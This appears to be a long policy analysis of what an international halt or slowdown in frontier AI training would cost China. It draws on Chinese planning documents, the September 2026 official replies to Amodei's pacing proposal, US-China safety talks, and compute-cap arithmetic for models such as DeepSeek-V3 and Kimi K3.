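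Official usage supports Costigan up to a point. The 2017 plan contained the same six characters in a phrase about mathematical models. Johnson quotes that phrase as an early sign of AGI ambitions, but he also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not go as far as using the term. He doesn't seem to read every occurrence as AGI either. In June 2025 MIIT used the first two characters for ordinary general-purpose large models, as opposed to industry models. The Beijing measures of 2023 have the full term in their title, but they also cover computing power, datasets and uses in medicine and finance, as any AI policy might.

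But by March 2026, millions of people in China already had AI on their phones that was general-purpose in the sense that one model could do many jobs. Officials would not need to explore pathways towards something that already existed, so in this sentence, at least, the term probably means something beyond current models, whichever translation one prefers. The text does not specify how far beyond. Costigan sees a longer-term goal, and notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, omitted it.

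The effect of a halt may depend more on how China pursues AGI than on what it calls the goal. Beijing's 2023 measures included robots and brain-inspired systems in the search for new paths, not only larger language models. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a related approach to AGI that Beijing scientists proposed in 2021, which would supplement large static models with agents that interact with real surroundings. Wuhan is testing a version, and there are plans to extend it nationwide. If Beijing has this kind of AGI in mind, a cap on very large training runs might disrupt its plans less than those of an American laboratory.

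### Secrecy and changes of mind

China could also have a frontier programme that appears in no published plan, though Sheehan doubts that the public emphasis on applications hides one. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (2025) is written as a debate, and its sceptic jokes that AI Plus means "AI + literally anything but AGI". He points out that Liang met Premier Li Qiang to discuss the 2025 work report, which then mentioned AI phones and computers.

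The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, which introduces an interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, gives two more reasons to doubt that China is racing all-out to AGI. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, and China refused Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration allowed their sale, when a country in such a race would presumably have bought every chip it could get.

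China's refusal of American chips is weaker evidence than it looks that the government doesn't want AGI. In December 2025 the US approved the sale of a better chip, the H200, and The Guardian reports that Beijing told customs agents not to let it in, because the government wants to end its reliance on foreign suppliers. A government with that aim could want AGI badly and still refuse the chips, if it were willing to wait for its own. The refusals are evidence that China is not in a hurry, but they fit Johnson's account of a state that wants to control the whole technology. Much of the frontier work he describes is also public, with its own institute, summit and city funding programmes.

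Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China and Taiwan at the US National Security Council, worries more that Beijing will change its mind. He told The Guardian in January 2026 that China's government was focused on AI's near-term benefits, and that nobody should assume the Party thought AGI was imminent. But he called the situation "highly fluid". Xi has declared that he wants China to lead the world in AI, and Gewirtz was not reassured by how Beijing interpreted that aim at the time, because its interpretation might be different a year later.

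In EUCLERA's translation, the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters. By the end of June, the State Council was calling for faster construction of them. This small change may only reflect growing demand for inference, but it shows how quickly the emphasis can shift.

Gewirtz's point implies that China would lose more from a long halt than its current policy suggests. A ten-year agreement would still bind Beijing if it decided in the second year that it needed frontier models after all. The freedom to change course has value even if Beijing never uses it, and an estimate based only on the Opinions would omit that value.

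People who expect a small loss can accept most of Johnson's history and still disagree with him. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds that the previous plan, for 2021 to 2025, treated AI mainly as a frontier research field, while the new one is about putting it to productive use and repeats many phrases from the Opinions almost word for word. So the new plan mentions AGI more explicitly, but as a whole it moved towards applications. The Davos panel reported by Geopolitechs broadly agreed that AI Plus is a deliberate effort to play down excitement about the frontier.

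Johnson's documents also don't show that Beijing shares the beliefs behind the American idea of an AGI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how US policy circles came to think that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. A government that believed all this would see enormous stakes in a halt, probably much larger than those seen by a government that merely funds AGI research along with fusion and quantum computing. Johnson's evidence therefore helps to predict what Beijing would ask for in return for signing, but China's loss would still depend on what better models would have done for its economy.

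### Living off the leader

Diffusion needs something to diffuse, and so far the supply of better models has come mostly from American companies.

A dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell how much Chinese developers depend on American models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) puts K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. The newsletter essay *America First* discusses the claim that Chinese laboratories get so close to the frontier by distilling American models. The essay says that K3 undoubtedly borrows something, but that borrowing can't explain everything the model does. Chinese laboratories have developed techniques that are now central to American models, and their teams are very capable.

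Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, published a rough estimate of how much each factor contributed to K3, though *America First* says it is unclear how confident Leech would be in it. The essay calls for a proper measure of how much of each new foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American ones. It acknowledges that without one, its main suggestion, that America could slow the whole world's progress by slowing its own, is speculation.

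Followers also benefit from knowing what is possible. At the January summit, Tencent's Yao Shunyu gave examples of the caution he sees in Chinese research (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). He said Chinese teams are confident of mastering pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, within months because it has been shown to work, even though it is very difficult. They are much less sure how to approach long-term memory or continual learning, which would let a model keep learning as it works, because they don't know whether either is possible.

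This kind of help can save a follower a great deal of money. Suppose that ten ideas look equally promising, only one works, and each costs 1 billion yuan to test. A laboratory that tries them in random order will spend 5.5 billion on average to find the one that works, while a follower that waits for the answer will spend 1 billion. If the resulting model is worth 20 billion to each country, a halt costs the leader 14.5 billion and the follower 19 billion, after subtracting the research spending each avoids. These figures are invented, and they leave out what the leader earns by being first, which could easily outweigh the cost of the search. But they show how a country that is behind can still lose more from a halt.

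Under a worldwide halt, China would lose future improvements whether K3's quality comes mostly from American models or mostly from Moonshot's own work, because both the American developers and Moonshot would stop. The exact share would matter much more if the United States stopped alone, which is the case that *America First* considers.

If the agreement let Chinese developers catch up, they could keep improving their models after the halt began. Existing American models would still show them what was possible, and those models' outputs might still be available to learn from. A co-founder of Zhipu has promised a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its ability to hack computer systems, by the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that IAPS, an American think tank, expects one in February 2027. A halt that allowed this would give China at least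 one more substantial improvement.

The supply of better models may matter less for China's standing against the United States. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that no single threshold of capability gives a permanent lead. If so, a China that had caught up with the best existing models and was better at installing them would be in a strong position, though it would still lack whatever better models would have added.

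### Agents, robots and scientists

The crack detector in the brake-disc plant may never need a newer model, but other parts of AI Plus probably will, if officials mean what they have written. The State Council wants agents to be very widely used by 2030, and it wants new, AI-driven ways of doing scientific research. In DigiChina's collection, Triolo notes that the Five-Year Plan ranks embodied intelligence with quantum technology and nuclear fusion, and counts humanoid robots among the critical strategic industries. The five-year plan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's top state research institution, also calls for greater use of AI in research, according to Business Standard.

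A modest improvement in a model could make agents much more useful. If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a hundred-step task about 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90% of the time. A foundry might well trust the second agent with its purchasing, but not the first. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the formula exaggerates the difference. Still, people who expect a large loss reason similarly. They think many valuable jobs are just beyond what current models can do reliably.

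Yao's unsolved problems would also affect an AI purchasing agent, which should remember that a supplier sent contaminated scrap in March and stop repeating an error once the buyer has corrected it. Engineers can store notes and feed them back to the model, which may be enough. If it isn't, the foundry will have to wait for research that a halt might prevent.

Using a model in robots may be hard to separate from training the next one. The Wuhan approach depends on machines that interact with their surroundings, and data from those interactions could help train better ones. The Five-Year Plan also says that valuable applications should drive the upgrading of models. These points support Johnson's "inseparable" pillars better than his own arguments do, because they give a practical reason why widespread use and better models might depend on each other. Under a strict halt, the robots would keep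 collecting data, but nobody could use it to improve them.

If such uses eventually provide most of AI Plus's value, the loss could be large even if most of today's projects continued.

A new model need not be a frontier model, though. Developers could train one to predict the strength of an alloy or steady a robot's grip, and it could be the best in the world at that job with no other abilities. A halt aimed at general-purpose models might leave this work alone, which would spare a good deal of the scientific programme and perhaps much of the robotics. It would help less with the purchasing agent, which has to read contracts, judge excuses and notice when a price looks wrong, and so needs much of the general ability that a halt would freeze.

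## What Chinese officials and scientists say about slowing down

One way to judge what a halt would cost China is to look at how its government reacts to proposals to slow down. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is sure it would refuse. "We can't pause," he said at a public event on 8 September 2026. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for American Progress that urges both governments to discuss slowing frontier AI, quotes his remarks. Within a week, Chinese officials and newspapers responded to an American slowdown proposal that would also have tightened chip controls on China. Their responses seemed to support Bessent's claim, but Beijing could refuse such a proposal whether or not a halt would cost it much.

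### The September replies

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked leading AI companies to slow down and asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him.

Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, replied the next day with an editorial accusing Amodei of trying to curb Chinese AI and shut China out of global rule-making (quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). The editorial added that excluding China would make people more likely to lose control of AI, so its writers evidently accept that this could happen. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributes a reply to China's commerce ministry, but the Cold War phrase came from Global Times, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*.

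China Daily followed with an editorial on Monday 14 September. It compared the three executives' alliance to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes more of the editorial, including an appeal for China and America to cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone.

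On the same Monday, Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody. The ministry added on Tuesday that a few countries or companies could not produce a workable solution by themselves. In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Forlini (2026) took this to mean that Xi Jinping, like Donald Trump, had rejected a slowdown. But in the remarks that news outlets quoted, Guo objected to confrontation and did not mention how fast anyone should train models.

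The Chinese government shares some of Amodei's worries about AI's dangers. On the day Guo spoke, China released an updated AI safety governance framework, written by an official cybersecurity standards body under the internet regulator's guidance. The framework describes a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable ones. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction "may exceed human anticipation and control", The Straits Times reports. Amodei had cited the same trend in arguing for a slowdown.

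That weekend the minister of state security had published an essay on six risks from AI, including one to the security of China's political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). In June, Premier Li Qiang had told a conference in Dalian that slow regulation could have serious consequences and that the risks of losing control of technology were growing (The Standard, *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*, 2026). None of these officials proposed slowing down as the remedy.

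Chinese commentators mostly questioned the Americans' sincerity. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to stop while it keeps going. Two days later, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. A state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so these articles are poor evidence of what Chinese specialists generally think. Still, Ma's point would apply to any slowdown that nobody could check, including one China proposed.

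### "Development is paramount"

Chinese scientists spoke more directly about pace at a forum on AI governance at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The South China Morning Post covered the discussion, and Kanchwala (2026) relayed its account on 3 December in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." He thinks regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry, but he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

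The scope of this exception is unclear. It might cover only a few badly behaved systems, and Chinese developers would then go on training everything else. But Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University and moderated the session, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. If he is right, a regulator enforcing Gao's rule might have to stop some training runs before anyone knew whether the finished model would be dangerous. Kanchwala does not report either man drawing this conclusion.

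Gong Ke, the strategy institute head who had spoken at Davos, wants evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. The comparison may leave more room for a halt than he intended, since aviation regulators sometimes ground aircraft. In March 2019, China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, after two crashes. That precedent could justify a halt after a serious AI accident, but probably not one based only on a prediction of an accident.

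Neither Gao nor Gong speaks for the government, but both addressed the pace of AI itself. Their remarks therefore suggest more strongly than the September replies do that influential people in China would dislike a halt on any terms.

### The terms on offer

Lianhe Zaobao reports that under Amodei's plan, America and its allies would slow down only once they had a wider lead over China, and that he expected export controls and related measures to widen that lead significantly within three to five years. In a mutual halt, American and Chinese developers would instead stop together under the same rules. Even a Chinese government that expected to lose nothing from a mutual halt would have had good reason to reject Amodei's plan.

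Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told the newspaper that Amodei's measures could have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property. But he said they would become competition policy if the real test became whether they delayed Chinese progress. He thinks the two countries disagree about how safety relates to development and who defines the safety rules, rather than about whether safety matters. He suggested starting with limited risks that neither side wants and that both can verify.

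None of the Chinese officials quoted in this coverage accepted or rejected a mutual halt with equal duties. China Central Television, the state broadcaster, came closest to listing terms in a post shortly before the September talks. Many observers took the post as a signal of Beijing's conditions, according to the Center for American Progress. The broadcaster wanted the two sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. It also wanted Washington to prove through outside audits that its rules bound American companies before asking China to restrict its own models.

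The think tank also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. Such regulation could in principle include a limit on training, but that is a generous reading. Two governments could test models together for years without stopping any training.

Washington hasn't offered a mutual halt either. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown. Bessent's claim that China is unwilling is therefore a prediction about an offer that neither government has made. The Center for American Progress finds some hope in the fact that he gave China's unwillingness as his reason, because he might reconsider if China cooperated, though it admits that he might not.

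### The dialogue after Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments have so far discussed AI warnings and testing rather than a halt. Their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) recalls that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted.

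At talks in September 2026, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed to set up a formal dialogue and an "incident line" for reporting AI accidents (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). Bessent wanted the two sides to agree next on which dangers mattered most, such as uncontrollable agents or hackers not backed by a state. Trump and Xi endorsed the channel at their summit a few days later (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, shortly before the two leaders met again, Bessent said in a speech that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

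Little of this visibly happened at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Xi called on the two countries to jointly prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety management, but the remarks by Xi and Bessent quoted elsewhere do not go that far. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump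 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Bessent and He did not appear to hold their planned follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and by early December it was unclear whether the dialogue or the incident channel was working. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that two days before the leaders met, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

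Washington tightened its chip controls again with a rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The rule requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, to stop Chinese firms from using them through data centres there. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

### What a refusal shows about cost

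A refusal is evidence that China would lose a lot from a halt only if Beijing would be less likely to refuse when the loss is small. Suppose, using invented figures, that Beijing would reject Amodei's terms with 95% probability if the loss were large and 90% if it were small, because the terms are bad for China in either case. Someone who had thought the two cases equally likely should then raise their probability of a large loss from 50% to about 51% after a refusal. If Washington instead offered an equal halt that both sides could check, and the probabilities of refusal were 80% and 30%, a refusal should raise it to about 73%. This difference illustrates why the September replies reveal so little about how much China would lose.

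The reasons Beijing gives, and what it agrees to, are more informative. There are at least three plausible explanations for its refusal, and they lead us to expect different behaviour:

| Explanation | What we would expect from Beijing |
|---|---|
| A halt would cost China a lot | It rejects equal terms as well as unequal ones, talks about lost growth, and resists limits even on the riskiest systems |
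| Beijing distrusts the terms | It complains about chip controls and about who writes the rules, accepts small steps that bind both sides, and resists intrusive inspection |
| Beijing is bargaining | It names a price, holds back concessions until it gets something, and softens when it does |

Gao's and Gong's remarks fit the first explanation best, since both men object to slowing AI in general. The official replies fit it less well, because officials and newspapers complained far more about American dominance than about lost growth. But a government that expected a large loss might not want to advertise how much it depended on better models. Gao's exception also fits it poorly, since systems that improve themselves might bring some of the largest gains from AI, and he seems willing to restrict at least those that rewrite their own goals.

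Distrust better explains the public record, both the complaints about exclusion and chips and Beijing's readiness to set up an incident line that commits it to very little. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts, describes similar worries voiced in private. Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations could become a way to gather intelligence on their companies, especially if inspectors get access to training data, code and model parameters. They doubt that an American promise would survive Congress or the next change in American politics. Some also worry that a deal between the two powers would undercut Beijing's support for the United Nations as the place to govern AI.

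These worries could prevent a halt even if it applied equally to both countries and did little harm to China's economy. An incident line requires one government to tell the other about accidents, but a halt requires each to be confident that the other isn't training in secret. If that meant letting foreign inspectors examine Chinese models, Beijing might well refuse.

One reason to think China is bargaining is that its delegation in Geneva wanted relief from export controls. Singer says Washington rejected a trade of "chips for safety" in 2024 and should do so again. The state broadcaster's conditions also look like an opening position. The Center for American Progress argues that America already meets much of the second condition, because it has restricted releases of American models but not Chinese open-weight models, and because Illinois will require outside audits. Beijing agreed to an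 incident line a few weeks after the post, which could mean its position is softening but is equally consistent with distrust.

The November refusal is harder to explain as bargaining for chips. Xi endorsed joint work on AI risks on the day the new chip rule took effect, and Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). A negotiator holding out for chips would probably have withheld that endorsement, even though it conceded little. Beijing has also refused Nvidia's chips before, so chips alone probably would not persuade it to accept a halt. In the same article, Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, suggests that Xi wanted to drag things out and keep talking. If so, we can infer even less from the refusal about what a halt would cost China, because a government may stall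 even when an agreement would cost it little.

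## What a halt would forbid, and which Chinese models it would reach

What a halt would cost China depends on the terms, and current proposals differ widely. One would ban training new models at the scale of those Chinese companies were releasing two years ago. Another would make a company wait two or three months before using its newest model to help build the next.

These proposals would leave existing models running. In Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary debate published on Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause explains that America and China would both slow the training of new models, while inference "could keep going ahead as planned". The terms of a halt would determine whether developers could also keep adapting, shrinking and replacing the models that AI Plus runs on.

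Most ideas for a halt or slowdown fall into four types: a low compute cap, a high compute cap, a ceiling on capability, and a slower pace. The table shows what Chinese developers could still do under each type if the same rules applied in every country. The low cap comes from a draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely. Amodei proposed the slower pace. The high cap and the ceiling are hypothetical, so their entries are inferences.

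| Activity | Cap at 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP | Ceiling at today's best capability | Slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New base models | Small runs only | Yes, though 10²⁵ may be too low for the largest | Yes, up to the ceiling | Yes, with delays at frontier companies |
| Post-training | Up to 10²³ FLOP on older models | Yes, within the cap | Yes, unless the result breaks the ceiling | Yes |
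| Industry models | Yes, with approval above 10²² FLOP | Yes | Yes, if the rule covers only general models | Yes |
| Distillation into smaller models | Probably, by approved methods | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not from American models without permission |
| Inference | Yes, with inspectors in larger data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The low cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training of existing models.

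*Taking control* (2023), an earlier proposal for a moratorium, also recommended starting at the main threshold, 10²⁴, because the vast majority of AI development needed far less. That is probably still true of AI development as a whole, which includes narrow systems such as crack detectors, but it is no longer true of China's leading general models.

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, shows why. The rule of thumb for training compute needs a small change here, because V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 671 billion in all, but only the 37 billion active ones count towards the arithmetic. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

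6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is more than three times the low cap, a third of 10²⁵ and about a thirtieth of 10²⁶.

The same calculation for the Chinese models of 2026 requires guesswork. For Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the result depends on how many are active and how much text Moonshot used for training. The table assumes that K3 activates between 3% and 6% of its parameters, compared with 5.5% for V3, and was trained on between 15 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. These ranges are illustrative guesses, not figures from Moonshot.

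| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the low cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, built from V3 | 37 billion | As V3, plus post-training | About 4 × 10²⁴, the estimate Scher and colleagues use | 4 |
| Kimi K3, low guess | 84 billion | 15 trillion | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| Kimi K3, high guess | 168 billion | 40 trillion | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 40 |

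The K3 figures leave out reinforcement learning, so the true total could be higher. Even the low guess is far above the cap, and only very odd assumptions would bring K3 under it.

Developers could still train new general models within the cap, and these would be more capable than earlier models trained with the same compute, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, matching V3 two years later would take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which a regulator could approve. Matching K3 would take another two to three and a half years of progress, which the draft is designed to prevent by restricting research into better algorithms. Without that restriction, the cap would become less effective every year.

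So Chinese laboratories could still train new base models under the low cap, but these would probably be worse than the ones they already had. A factory would have little reason to switch to one, except perhaps for a job that needed a small model.

The cap would hardly affect ordinary fine-tuning. Below the 10²² threshold, where nobody needs permission, a developer could train a model of V3's size on another 45 billion tokens, or about 450,000 books at 100,000 tokens each. A hospital group or a mining company is unlikely to have that much useful text. Scher and colleagues also want explicit exemptions for safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars, so most of the industry models the ministries have asked for could go ahead.

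The reinforcement learning behind capable agents takes more compute, because the model has to generate many attempts as well as learn from them. The gap between V3 and R1 in the table implies that DeepSeek used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to turn V3 into R1, seven times the draft's limit on post-training. That figure is unreliable because it is the difference between two rough estimates, and the real one may be much lower. Even so, developers turning existing models into better agents would probably reach the limit long before developers teaching them about alloys.

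Whether a halt would allow distillation depends on how its rules are drafted. Suppose a company takes an existing model with 7 billion parameters and trains it on a trillion tokens generated by V3. The training takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, and generating the text takes another 7.4 × 10²². The job would be within the post-training limit if regulators counted only the training, but would exceed it if they counted both. The company would also have to use a method on the approved list, because Scher and colleagues want inspectors to check that medium-sized runs contain no new techniques.

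Inference would continue, but often under supervision. The draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s (a powerful Nvidia chip), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs a plausible 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. A foundry with a single server would fall below the limit, but a city's computing centre would exceed it, and inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the centre's chips to make sure they were used only for inference. The Chinese government already suspects that joint testing is a cover for spying, so it could object to this access more than to losing the models.

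The draft would also conflict with the Opinions themselves. Clause 7 promises support for new model architectures and more efficient training, which are close to the research that Scher and colleagues want to stop. They hope to keep the ban narrow and think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. But many of those people are Chinese, and the State Council has just told its ministries to help them.

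### Higher caps

The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP come from laws that don't limit training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model, whose developer must make certain disclosures. Negotiators might use either number in a treaty simply because regulators already know it.

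A cap of 10²⁶ operations would leave Chinese developers plenty of room, since it is about 30 times the computing used to train V3 and at least twice the high guess for K3. A cap of 10²⁵ would still allow V3 but might rule out K3. American companies would probably reach either cap first because they have much more computing power, so a high cap would tend to narrow the gap between the two countries.

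The cap would also be a poor way to stop progress unless it came with a ban on research. If the threefold trend continued, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve in two years what 9 × 10²⁵ achieves now. Chinese developers could keep replacing the models behind AI Plus with better ones, though these would not be as good as they would have been without the cap.

A treaty's effect would also depend on how it counts compute. California adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. If a treaty did the same, a developer that had used its whole allowance on the base model would have none left for a large upgrade. A sensible developer would train a smaller base model and save some of the allowance for later.

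### A ceiling on capability

A ban on exceeding today's best capability would limit what models can do, not how much compute developers use. Once Chinese developers had caught up, they could keep replacing their models with equally capable ones that were newer, cheaper or better suited to Chinese customers. If the compute needed to reach a given capability kept falling threefold a year, training a model at the ceiling would take a twenty-seventh as much after three years. The model might also be small enough to run on a factory's own server, though a reduction in training compute does not guarantee this.

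This may be the form of real halt that suits AI Plus best, since developers would be left to compete mostly on price, reliability and ease of use. But it is very hard to write into law, because somebody would have to measure the ceiling. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Models are better at some things and worse at others, and a laboratory may never have released its best model. If American companies' secret models set the ceiling, Chinese developers would have more room to improve, but they couldn't know how much.

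At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people. As a yardstick, they suggested perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate it differently, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Perplexity would also miss much of the skill at completing tasks that reinforcement learning adds. A purchasing agent could become far more capable without getting better at predicting text.

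This creates a problem for post-training. A developer might take a permitted base model, train it on thousands of office tasks and end up with the best office agent in the world. A strict regulator would call that a breach, while a lenient one might allow any improvement that stayed within one kind of work. An industry model that beat every frontier model at its one job would raise the same question. Much of the value of AI Plus could depend on which view regulators took.

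A ceiling can also be set well above today's models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. If other countries adopted a rule like that, it might not affect a Chinese factory for years. China would mainly be giving up superintelligent AI, the stag in Graylin's hunt.

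### A slower pace

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he thinks developers can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the first reason seems to apply only if China does not stop as well. He would like Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

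Amodei asks for laws that would require risk assessments, tests, and outside evaluators working inside frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes two of his principles that bear on training. The first would bar a company, for an initial period of 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except in safety work. The second would let a regulator block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to a compute cap, but he gives no values for them.

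The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as self-improvement in which no human takes part. AI Plus does not require this, and people could still use AI to assist their research.

Even if Chinese companies had to obey the same rule, the delay would be modest. Suppose a developer releases a new model generation every six months and the full wait is added to each cycle. Generations would then come every eight or nine months, and China would get about four in three years instead of six. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with the older model in the meantime. Blocking training runs could set China back much further, but nobody can estimate how far until someone sets the thresholds.

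Critics think Anthropic's plan to pace the frontier is far too weak. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and has promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) imagines six more model generations between a takeoff in self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability, so the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. If he is right that such a wait achieves very little, China would not lose much from it.

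Many people who want AI development to slow down also want the use of AI to keep spreading. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks almost everyone who signed an open letter on pacing would like better chatbots, doctors and science, but doesn't want superintelligence in 2027.

One version of pacing might help AI Plus. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited figures for how they use their chips, so that outsiders can check whether they have moved any away from capabilities research. In its illustrative example, the share of chips used for this research falls from 66% to 20%, while the share used to serve customers rises from about a fifth to 51%. If Chinese developers made a similar change, they could serve perhaps two and a half times as many requests with the same chips, a considerable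 benefit in a country short of them.

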